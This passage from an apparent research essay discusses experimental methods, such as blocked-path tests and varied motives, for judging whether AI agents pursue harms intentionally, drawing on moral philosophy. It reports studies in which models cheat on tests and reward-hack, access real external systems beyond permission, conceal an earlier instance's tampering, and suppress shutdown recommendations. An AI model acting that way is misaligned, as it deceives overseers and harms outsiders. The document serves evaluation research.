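The missing condition would block the harmful route but leave a legitimate way to complete the task. For the cloud-credit job, a tester could start with runs in which the agent took another team's credits even though the official route was working. The tester would then repeat those runs with that transfer disabled, the official route still open, and a second team's credits available on the same terms. The tester would measure how often the agent took the second team's credits instead of using the official route.

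Even this would be hard to interpret, because an agent that just likes quick solutions would also turn to the second team. A harm-only block would work better. The tester could let the transfer go through, then have the finance department immediately refill the first team's budget and show the agent the new balance. An agent that wanted credits would already have them, so only an agent that wanted some team to run short would have a reason to move on to the second.

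Collecting enough harmful runs to start from is inconvenient but feasible. At the baseline rate of 4 in 210, getting 50 of them would take about 2,600 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that reproducing their results costs around $300, so at similar prices the initial runs would cost less than $500. A tester could save money by using only the models and jobs with the most shortcuts, but the result would apply to fewer agents.

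The closest experiment on finished agents is Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which blocked shortcuts but left the honest route open. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by cheating. In one run, OpenAI's o3 copied its answers from a file that was not meant for it. When Thaman removed access to that material, o3 did the work itself. Across the benchmark, blocking shortcuts reduced cheating from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed their tasks as often as before.

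That is what one would expect from agents that cheat because it is convenient. But we can't tell from these overall rates how many agents looked for another shortcut after losing one, or whether an equally easy one was still available. The 0.8% could include a few persistent agents that rerouted, or only agents that came across a remaining shortcut by chance. The models are also old now, and Thaman found that some that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

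In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed rerouting in language models during training. They trained the models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The rate of cheating, in which a program passed those tests but failed the complete set, eventually rose to about 65%. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the model switched to others that still earned a reward. Rewarding it for correct programs suppressed the cheating, but the cheating quickly returned when the researchers went back to the incomplete tests.

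This resembles a successful blocked-path test but differs in two ways. First, the model kept learning after the block, so it may have learned the new form of cheating from the rewards that followed, whereas Tolman's rats had to choose a detour before they had any practice with the new barrier. Second, all the loopholes led to a passing score, so the rerouting is evidence that training had directed the model toward passing the tests, and the faulty programs could still have been incidental.

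### A detour that avoided the harm

Another kind of rerouting appeared when Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly writing that the systems were simulated.

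Anthropic edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in the original record. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge this, but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the live internet always stopped it from carrying out its harmful plan by the original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated system where it could carry out the same step.

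Unlike the farm agent that turns to the well, the model in those reruns rerouted to something that would serve its exercise without affecting outsiders, which suggests that harming them was not its aim. Anthropic likewise found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, but it did find recklessness, since only an explicit statement stopped the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, so the agents had no harmless way to succeed, as in the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

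The reruns also suggested a rival explanation for rerouting. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of cases when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity created a kind of momentum to continue. A farm agent that has spent hours draining water might switch to the well for the same reason, so the farmer should compare how it responds to blocks early and late in a run. If it reroutes only after a long spell of pumping, momentum is the more likely explanation.

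### Changing the reasons instead of the routes

Some researchers have changed the reasons an agent might have for taking a route, rather than blocking the route. They call this kind of investigation *model forensics*. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) illustrates its purpose with the example of an AI agent that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should stop a confused agent, but not one that is deliberately evading oversight. The post therefore predicts that an agent with a motive will reroute, which is also the premise of the blocked-path test, but the group's experiments mostly test motives in other ways.

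In one of them, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, the number-guessing task mentioned earlier, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The model cheated by looking up the answer in 76.8% of runs. The researchers then made the hints more reliable, which made the task easier to do honestly, but the model could still look up the answer. Cheating fell steadily, to 8.1% of runs when the hints were always right.

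Most of the cheating therefore depended on how hard it was to succeed honestly. The remaining 8.1% did not, because an ordinary search would have been certain to find the number. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues suggest that these runs reflect either harmless file-reading or a default tendency to cheat. The equivalent test on the farm would be to gradually lower the price of reservoir water. If the agent still used the well when reservoir water was free, the need for cheap water would no longer explain its choice.

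A programming task gave a similar result. Kimi K2 Thinking had to correct many existing errors before saving its work, and in 13% of runs it avoided doing so, against its instructions. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they asked the model what someone else should do in that position, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably understood the task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* attributes the behaviour to laziness, meaning a tendency to avoid laborious work.

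The researchers also tested whether the model would hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the omission, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cutting corners. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, since the model might have suspected a test or not understood what the choice implied. *Model Incrimination* (2026), the group's paper on six such environments, is equally cautious about this case. It also concludes that leading models cheat strategically, while weaker models do not.

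### When an agent has several reasons

Changing one reason at a time can be misleading, as it was with Alice's donation to charity. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found an example in the earlier task where a model works on an email to investors in a surveillance company. Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material reduced this to 35%, a much larger drop than from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several reasons together.

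The company's location affected the warning rate, but other reasons were enough to produce a warning without it, which hid the effect at first. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warnings from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed several of the other reasons, including signs that the pitch was misleading, the same move reduced the warnings from 19% to 3%.

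A farm agent might want the wetland dry both to get rid of the birds and to drive machinery across it. If nets protected the crop from the birds, the agent would still drain the wetland for the machinery, and the farmer might wrongly conclude that the birds had never been a reason. The farmer would need to run the test with only the nets, with only a road for the machinery, and with both.

The group also varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to the company's landlords. If the model had only been objecting to surveillance in general, the rates would have been more even. The pattern suggests that it was also protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. Varying who is affected could be equally useful in a harm test. If an agent dries out one neighbour's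 wetland but leaves another neighbour's identical wetland alone, its goal may involve the first neighbour specifically.

In another task, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which a supposed earlier instance of itself admitted making an evaluation too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When later asked whether anything was suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. That fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee with the same concern, so a desire to prevent a harmful use of AI seems to explain less of the concealment than the first result suggested.

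The researchers conclude that R1 was largely trying to be consistent with its earlier self. Concern about weapons may still have contributed, because R1 almost never concealed tampering that the earlier instance had done for fun. Concealment also fell greatly when the researchers removed the note's request that the reader understand its author's decision. An investigator who had changed only the reason for the tampering would have seen a large effect and might not have discovered that it also mattered who had done it.

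### Which circumstances change behaviour

These case studies each cover one or two models. In a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested many more in simulated workplaces. They measured *unsanctioned behaviour*, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. Six of the 12 features they varied were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to replace the AI and signs that humans would review its actions. The other six included the date and how strongly the instructions encouraged independence.

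The two groups of features explained behaviour about equally well. Among the strategic features, an explicit goal and the goal conflict had the largest effects, each changing the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied a lot. Explicitly discouraging actions that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

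UK AISI thinks the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment and were not just isolated failures. It leaves open why goal conflict has its effect. A model may delete a message because doing so serves its goal, or because the conflict draws its attention to the message. A farmer faces the same uncertainty after telling the agent about a pipe to the wetland.

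Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its apparent purpose, such as keeping the AI in service, which comes close to a harm-only block. This made little difference, whereas in *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues almost eliminated use of the shortcut by removing its value for the assigned job. The results seem to conflict, but the two studies varied different kinds of usefulness.

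Taken at face value, the two results suggest that agents are influenced more by whether an act helps with their task than by whether it achieves a goal of their own. If so, most of the harm would be incidental. But the studies used different models and settings, and effectiveness may have mattered little in the second study only because it was less prominent.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for self-preservation. A model that interferes with shutdown less often than another may care less about staying in operation, or it may just be more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare attempts to interfere when interference could change the outcome with attempts when it could not. A guarantee test makes the same comparison for a harmful outcome.

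### Declining a harm and never reaching it

Low rates of harm can also mislead. An agent may cause no harm because it considered the harmful option and rejected it, or because it never got far enough to consider it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate these cases. Their model has an assigned goal that it can preserve only by doing something harmful. They classify each response as taking the harmful action, refusing and accepting the loss of the goal, or doing neither. The rate of harm is then a product:

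P(harm) = P(harm or refusal) × P(harm, given harm or refusal).

Suppose two farm agents each use the well in 10% of runs after the farmer locks the river pump. This overall rate doesn't show how often each agent uses the well once it has found it. The first finds the well every time and rejects it in 90% of runs. The second finds it in only 12.5% of runs but uses it in 80% of those. If the farmer gave both a better map, the first would still use the well in 10% of runs, while the second might use it in 80%.

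Jaipersaud and Creager presented the same conflicts in several ways, from a choice between two letters to a simulated mailbox that the model had to explore. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is now old. In the settings where it worked as an agent, low rates of harm were mostly due to runs that ended in neither harm nor refusal. The model caused harm less often when it had to discover more for itself. A more capable agent might discover more, so these low rates are not very reassuring.

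When the model did face a simple choice, it seemed to weigh the goal against the harm. The researchers had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and used the comparisons to score each goal and harm. Added together, the effects of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in its choices on conflicts the researchers had held back. The model was more likely to cause harm when the goal was more important and to refuse when the harm was more severe. An agent would behave this way if it counted the harm as a reason not to act, like the farm agent that regrets harming the wetland but needs the water.

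Their categories need one change for a blocked-path test. "Neither" includes runs in which the model takes a safe alternative, so it would group an agent that considered the well and chose the reservoir with one that never learned about the well. The farmer should count these two cases separately, by checking in the logs whether the agent looked up the well and saw where its water came from.

The same distinction matters for a result from Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found that removing a single tool cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, from 59% of runs to less than 10%. The interpretation depends on what the tool did. If the agents needed it to carry out the scheme, removing it closed a route, and the drop may reflect lost ability. If it supplied the information that made scheming attractive, the agents may never have faced the choice of whether to scheme. If it did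 neither, the behaviour was probably fragile, and a stable goal would explain it poorly.

*Instrumental Choices* shows how a tester can make refusals easier to recognise. In one run with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 gave a clear refusal, reporting that the team was still short of credits and that a transfer would need the finance department's approval. But in the follow-up runs where agents received only a reminder, most of those that avoided the shortcut left the job unfinished, and the scores don't show why. The approved report gave agents a way to record the obstacle, and 14 of 18 runs ended with one. On the farm, a routine form listing the water sources the agent had considered would serve the same purpose, if the agent also filled it in on days when every pump was working.

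## What kind of pursuit a positive result supports

Suppose the farmer has run the test with its controls. When a pipe refilled the wetland whenever the river pump ran, the agent switched from the cheap river water to the well. It did not switch on a copy of the farm where the same pumps drained a gravel pit. Then the agent very probably acted partly because doing so would dry the wetland. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, accepts a similar inference in a much graver setting. Kamm argues that if a state replaces a military strategy that spares an ethnic group with one that destroys the group and works no better, it intended the destruction, even if it also had a military aim.

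But the farmer still doesn't know why the agent wanted a dry wetland, or whether it wanted something else that comes with one. The result also doesn't show whether the agent would act this way under another prompt or on another farm.

### Taking away the birds

In the variant with the birds, repeating the test with nets over the crop shows whether the agent wants the wetland dry only to help the harvest or as an end in itself. In the first case it goes back to the river, and in the second it stays with the well. Either way, the agent was pursuing the harm in the original test. As Kamm notes, a government that destroys a group only because this will win it an election still intends to destroy the group.

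An agent may also have both reasons. Suppose 4 of the 6 it gains from a dry wetland come from the crop it saves and 2 from a preference for dry wetlands. With the nets up, the well is worth 88 and the river 90, so the agent stops rerouting, and the farmer might wrongly conclude that the harm was only a means. The farmer could catch this mistake by repeating the test with cheaper well water. At a price of 11 instead of 14, the well is worth 91, more than the river, so the agent goes back to it.

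The agent may keep using the well because it doesn't believe the nets work, so it should first see a season or two of undamaged harvests. It may also dislike the birds, which the nets leave alive. The farmer can check this on a copy of the farm with no birds. Or the agent may have learned to dry wetlands when doing so did help, like the game-playing agent that kept collecting keys it could not use. Such a leftover means is as bad as an end when it comes to repair, because the agent continues even after the means stops being useful.

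Kamm describes a case in which the harm is neither an end nor a means. Bombers destroy a military facility, and grief for civilians killed in the raid keeps the town from rebuilding it. Without the deaths, the raid would be pointless and the bombers would call it off. Kamm argues that they bomb *because* the deaths will occur but not *in order to* cause them. To tell the two apart, Kamm asks whether the bombers would do anything more, however easy and risk-free, to kill the civilians if the raid had left them alive.

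On the farm, the birds might eat so much that watering the crop is worthwhile only if the wetland dries. If the pipe then kept the wetland wet, one agent might stop watering and another might dig a ditch to drain it. By Kamm's test, only the second agent has shown that it was trying to dry the wetland. An agent that only weighs benefits against drawbacks would dig any ditch that had no drawbacks of its own, so the first agent must have some reason against seeking the harm.

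### Incentives to control the wetland

Everitt and colleagues define a formal counterpart of harm as a means, which they call an *instrumental control incentive*. Take a variable X, such as the state of the wetland, and imagine that the agent's decision could change X and leave everything else as it was. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, such a change would make a difference to expected utility:

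E[U, with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U].

When the river pump is locked and the birds are present, the agent's best choice is the well, which is worth 92. If the well provided the same water at the same price but left the wetland as wet as the reservoir would have, it would be worth 86. The two values differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the wetland. With nets over the crop, both values are 86 and the agent no longer has that incentive.

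Like intention as Ward and colleagues define it, an incentive of this kind requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to utility. But the reluctant agent has the incentive without the intention. It gets 87 from the river and would get 90 if the wetland somehow stayed wet, so it has an incentive to control the wetland, though it would use that control to keep the wetland wet. The definition also covers an agent that values a dry wetland directly. The harm is a means when the chain passes through the harvest, which is the link the nets cut.

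The analysis also suggests a repair. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding their post-recommending system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The farmer could similarly reward the agent for the harvest that a model predicts from the water delivered, with bird damage held at its usual level. If the prediction doesn't fully leave out the wetland, the incentive returns. Even with this repair, the analysis describes what an optimal agent would gain under a given objective, and a trained agent may have learned to pursue something else.

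### Wetland or groundwater

Suppose low groundwater also helps the crop, because waterlogged roots rot. Pumping from the river or the well lowers the groundwater, and the pipe that refilled the wetland also soaked the surrounding soil. The agent may then have switched to pumping from the well to lower the groundwater, drying the wetland only as a by-product.

Moral philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *closeness problem*. It is a long-standing objection to the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms only as side effects. The objection, as *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) explains it, is that intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend the harm itself. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of explorers in a flooding cave who blow up a fat man blocking the only exit and say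 that they wanted only to clear it. It also reports Bennett's argument that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends, since his plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards.

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, and Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, reply that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so killing them is his means. Likewise, a farm agent that drains the wetland only to get a low reading on its gauge is using the draining as a means. But Delaney discusses a harder case, from Mark Johnston, in which an enemy will surrender on seeing nuclear explosions over towns on a screen. The explosions bring about the surrender, and the deaths contribute nothing to it. The groundwater case is similar because low groundwater would help the crop even if the wetland stayed wet.

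Delaney suggests that some effects are so closely connected to a means that a rational agent cannot intend one without the other, but admits that nobody has said precisely how close the connection must be. Delaney quotes Bennett's proposal that it is close enough when an ordinary person cannot conceive of separating the two, as with burning someone to a cinder and killing them.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness. On his account, the worse kind of agency is deliberately involving people in something for one's own purposes, in a way that leads to their harm. Fischer and colleagues object with a case in which Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library so that Jack can ask Mary for a date. Sam leaves for a coffeehouse and dies in a car accident on the way. Quinn's definition puts Jack in the worse category, and a tighter reading that excuses Jack arguably excuses Terror Bomber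 too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* finds that no clear resolution has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

A tester has an easier job than these philosophers, because the tester wants to know which changes would alter the agent's behaviour and can often make those changes. The farmer could put a waterproof liner under the wetland, so that the pipe keeps the wetland wet while the groundwater falls. An agent that wants low groundwater would then have no reason to leave the river pump, which already lowers it, while an agent that wants the wetland dry would still move to the well. The farmer can then do the reverse, letting the wetland dry while trenches keep the groundwater high. Running both versions matters because the agent may want both outcomes.

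The agent might also care about the wetland only as a sign that the pump is drawing water. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Bennett makes a similar point about the bombers. If each supposes that nobody will die and infers that his bombs will not have exploded, both will call off the raid. To distinguish them, Bennett has each consider only what would result from nobody dying, and ignore what it would imply about earlier events. On the farm, the soil-moisture readings serve this purpose, because an agent that can see the crops getting their water has no reason to take a wet wetland as a sign of a broken pump.

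Sometimes no block can separate two outcomes because they are the same event. Pruss imagines a magnate who will give billions to famine relief if you shoot the first mammal you see in his zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The mammal's death is the zookeeper's death, so a tester could not block one and allow the other. The tester could instead change which mammal you see first. If you would have shot a giraffe just as readily, you did not shoot the zookeeper because he was human. Pruss would still hold you responsible for his death, since it is part of what you accomplished. Similarly, if a wetland is just the place where groundwater reaches the surface, the farmer can run the agent on a farm where the low ground is an ordinary meadow and see whether it lowers the groundwater there.

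If a dry wetland and low groundwater went together on every farm the agent could encounter, no test of its behaviour could show which one it was pursuing. Not knowing would matter little to the farmer, because both aims would lead to the same choices and call for the same repairs. The difference might still affect how people judge the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. To reduce this bias, it would be wise to have someone read the logs without knowing whether the agent was draining a wetland or a gravel pit.

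### A goal, an instruction or a role

Ward and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advice to call an ambulance to its fine-tuning, the later training that made it helpful and harmless. The model's efforts to make a user say "banana" came from a line in the prompt. Both behaviours passed the same test for intention, so passing does not show where an aim came from.

A farm agent might be drying the wetland because of a lasting goal from its training, or because it was prompted to keep birds off the crop by any means. Or it might be playing a role, if the prompt describes it as the ruthless manager of a farm feuding with its neighbour. A folder of angry letters from a previous manager could also suggest that role without anyone explicitly assigning it.

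The farmer can tell these sources apart by replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length, replacing the role with that of a plain assistant, or doing both. The table shows whether an agent with only one source would still reroute to the well.

| Source of the pursuit | Instruction replaced | Role replaced | Both replaced, on a new farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No | Yes | No |
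| Role the model has taken up | Yes | No | No |
| Lasting goal from training | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a dry wetland is worth the cost there |

If the instruction and the role would each be enough to produce the behavior, replacing only one won't change it, so the farmer also needs to test the agent on the original farm with both replaced. The instruction may also have suggested the role. To check, the farmer can keep the instruction and give the agent a role with the opposite interests, such as warden of the wetland. If the agent still drains the wetland, it is probably not doing so to stay in character. The farmer can also reword the instruction, since an agent that is following its meaning should respond the same way to a paraphrase.

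A pursuit that comes from the prompt is easier to fix than one that comes from training, because the farmer can rewrite a prompt in a minute. But if the prompt asked only for the largest possible harvest, the model worked out for itself that it should dry the wetland, and it may find a different harmful method when someone gives it a different task. A goal from training can also depend on circumstances, for example by appearing only when a harvest is at risk. "Lasting" therefore means only that the pursuit has continued under the variations the farmer has tried.

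### From the tested farms to the next one

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an agent's behaviour in tested environments constrains its behaviour in new ones. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts what each action leads to in the tested environments. The observer sees the agent's actions, the circumstances and how well things turn out by the agent's standards, but not the model.

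In their example, a medical AI has learned how patients respond to two treatments. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, or which treatment it would choose.

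Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule an action out. In the simplest case, every outcome is a success or a failure, the agent has no other information, and the new setting forces some condition *z* to hold. Let P*a*(*z*, success) be the probability, when the agent takes action *a* in the tests, that *z* holds and the outcome is a success. The observer can rule out action *b* exactly when some other action *a* satisfies

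P*a*(*z*, success) + P*b*(*z*, failure) > 1.

For the medical AI, the sum is 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The sum can't exceed 1 if *z* held in at most half of the tests of each action. Suppose the farmer wants to know whether the agent would use the well on a farm where a dam keeps the river low. If the river was low in 40% of the test seasons, the tests can't rule out the well, however the agent behaved. Suppose instead that the river was low in 80% of them. If in 70% of the seasons that tested the reservoir the river was low and the reservoir succeeded, and in 60% of the seasons that tested the well the river was low and the well failed, the sum is 1.3 and the farmer can rule out the well.

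"Success" here means success by the agent's own measure, and the farmer doesn't know the measure of an agent that pursues a dry wetland. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer has no idea how the agent's measure relates to the visible one, the tests rule out nothing. A positive result on the blocked-path test helps because the farmer can infer from it that the agent's measure probably includes the wetland.

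More varied tests also help. If the farmer sets some of the new conditions directly, for instance by simulating a low river, the limits are tighter than those from the original environment alone. But if the agent learns only that something about the river has changed, and nobody knows what, no amount of earlier data rules out any action. These are worst-case results because they allow for every causal model that fits the data. Someone who knows how the farm's water flows can rule out many of those models and predict more. Without such knowledge, a positive result supports a claim about farms like the tested ones, and applying it to other farms requires a further assumption.

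### Whether pursuit requires a mental state

Some researchers define intention by how behaviour changes under intervention, so for them a positive result needs no further support from facts about the agent's mind. Ward and colleagues note that researchers often write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something without explaining what this means. A definition that testers can apply gives the phrase a precise meaning. Bellot and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whose view a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. Bellot and colleagues similarly use a causal model to represent an agent's decisions, without claiming anything about how the agent works inside.

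Many philosophers, however, hold that intention depends on beliefs or desires. According to Bennett, what someone intends depends on which of their beliefs motivate the action. He tells the two bombers apart by their dispositions to behave differently, but denies that an intention is just a disposition of this kind. Pruss locates intention entirely in the will, so that even a brain in a vat could intend things it has no power to bring about. The role of desire is more disputed than that of belief. Delaney argues that people can intend what they do not want in any ordinary sense, as when tuna fishermen cast nets over dolphins they would rather not kill.

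Ward and colleagues' two definitions are guaranteed to agree only for an ideally rational agent. For real agents, the behavioural definition may include too much, and the belief-based definition is harder to apply because nobody can read a language model's beliefs directly. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour gives only loose bounds on how much harm it believes it is causing.

"Pursued", as applied to the wetland, falls between the two. It implies that something in the agent registers whether the wetland is dry and steers the agent's actions accordingly, which is part of what a belief and an aim do in a person. It doesn't imply that the agent feels anything or understands what a wetland is.

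The two sides would disagree about an agent that wants to empty Tank 3 for cleaning but is reading a wetland gauge mislabelled "Tank 3". It switches from pump to pump until the reading falls. Its behaviour depends on the water level in the wetland, so by the behavioural definition it intends to dry the wetland, even though it believes it is emptying a tank. Ward and colleagues can avoid that verdict only by requiring the tester's causal model to match the agent's, which makes the verdict depend on the agent's beliefs again. The farmer can correct the label and rerun the test. If the agent stops, it was not trying to dry the wetland. If it continues, the wrong label no longer explains its behaviour.
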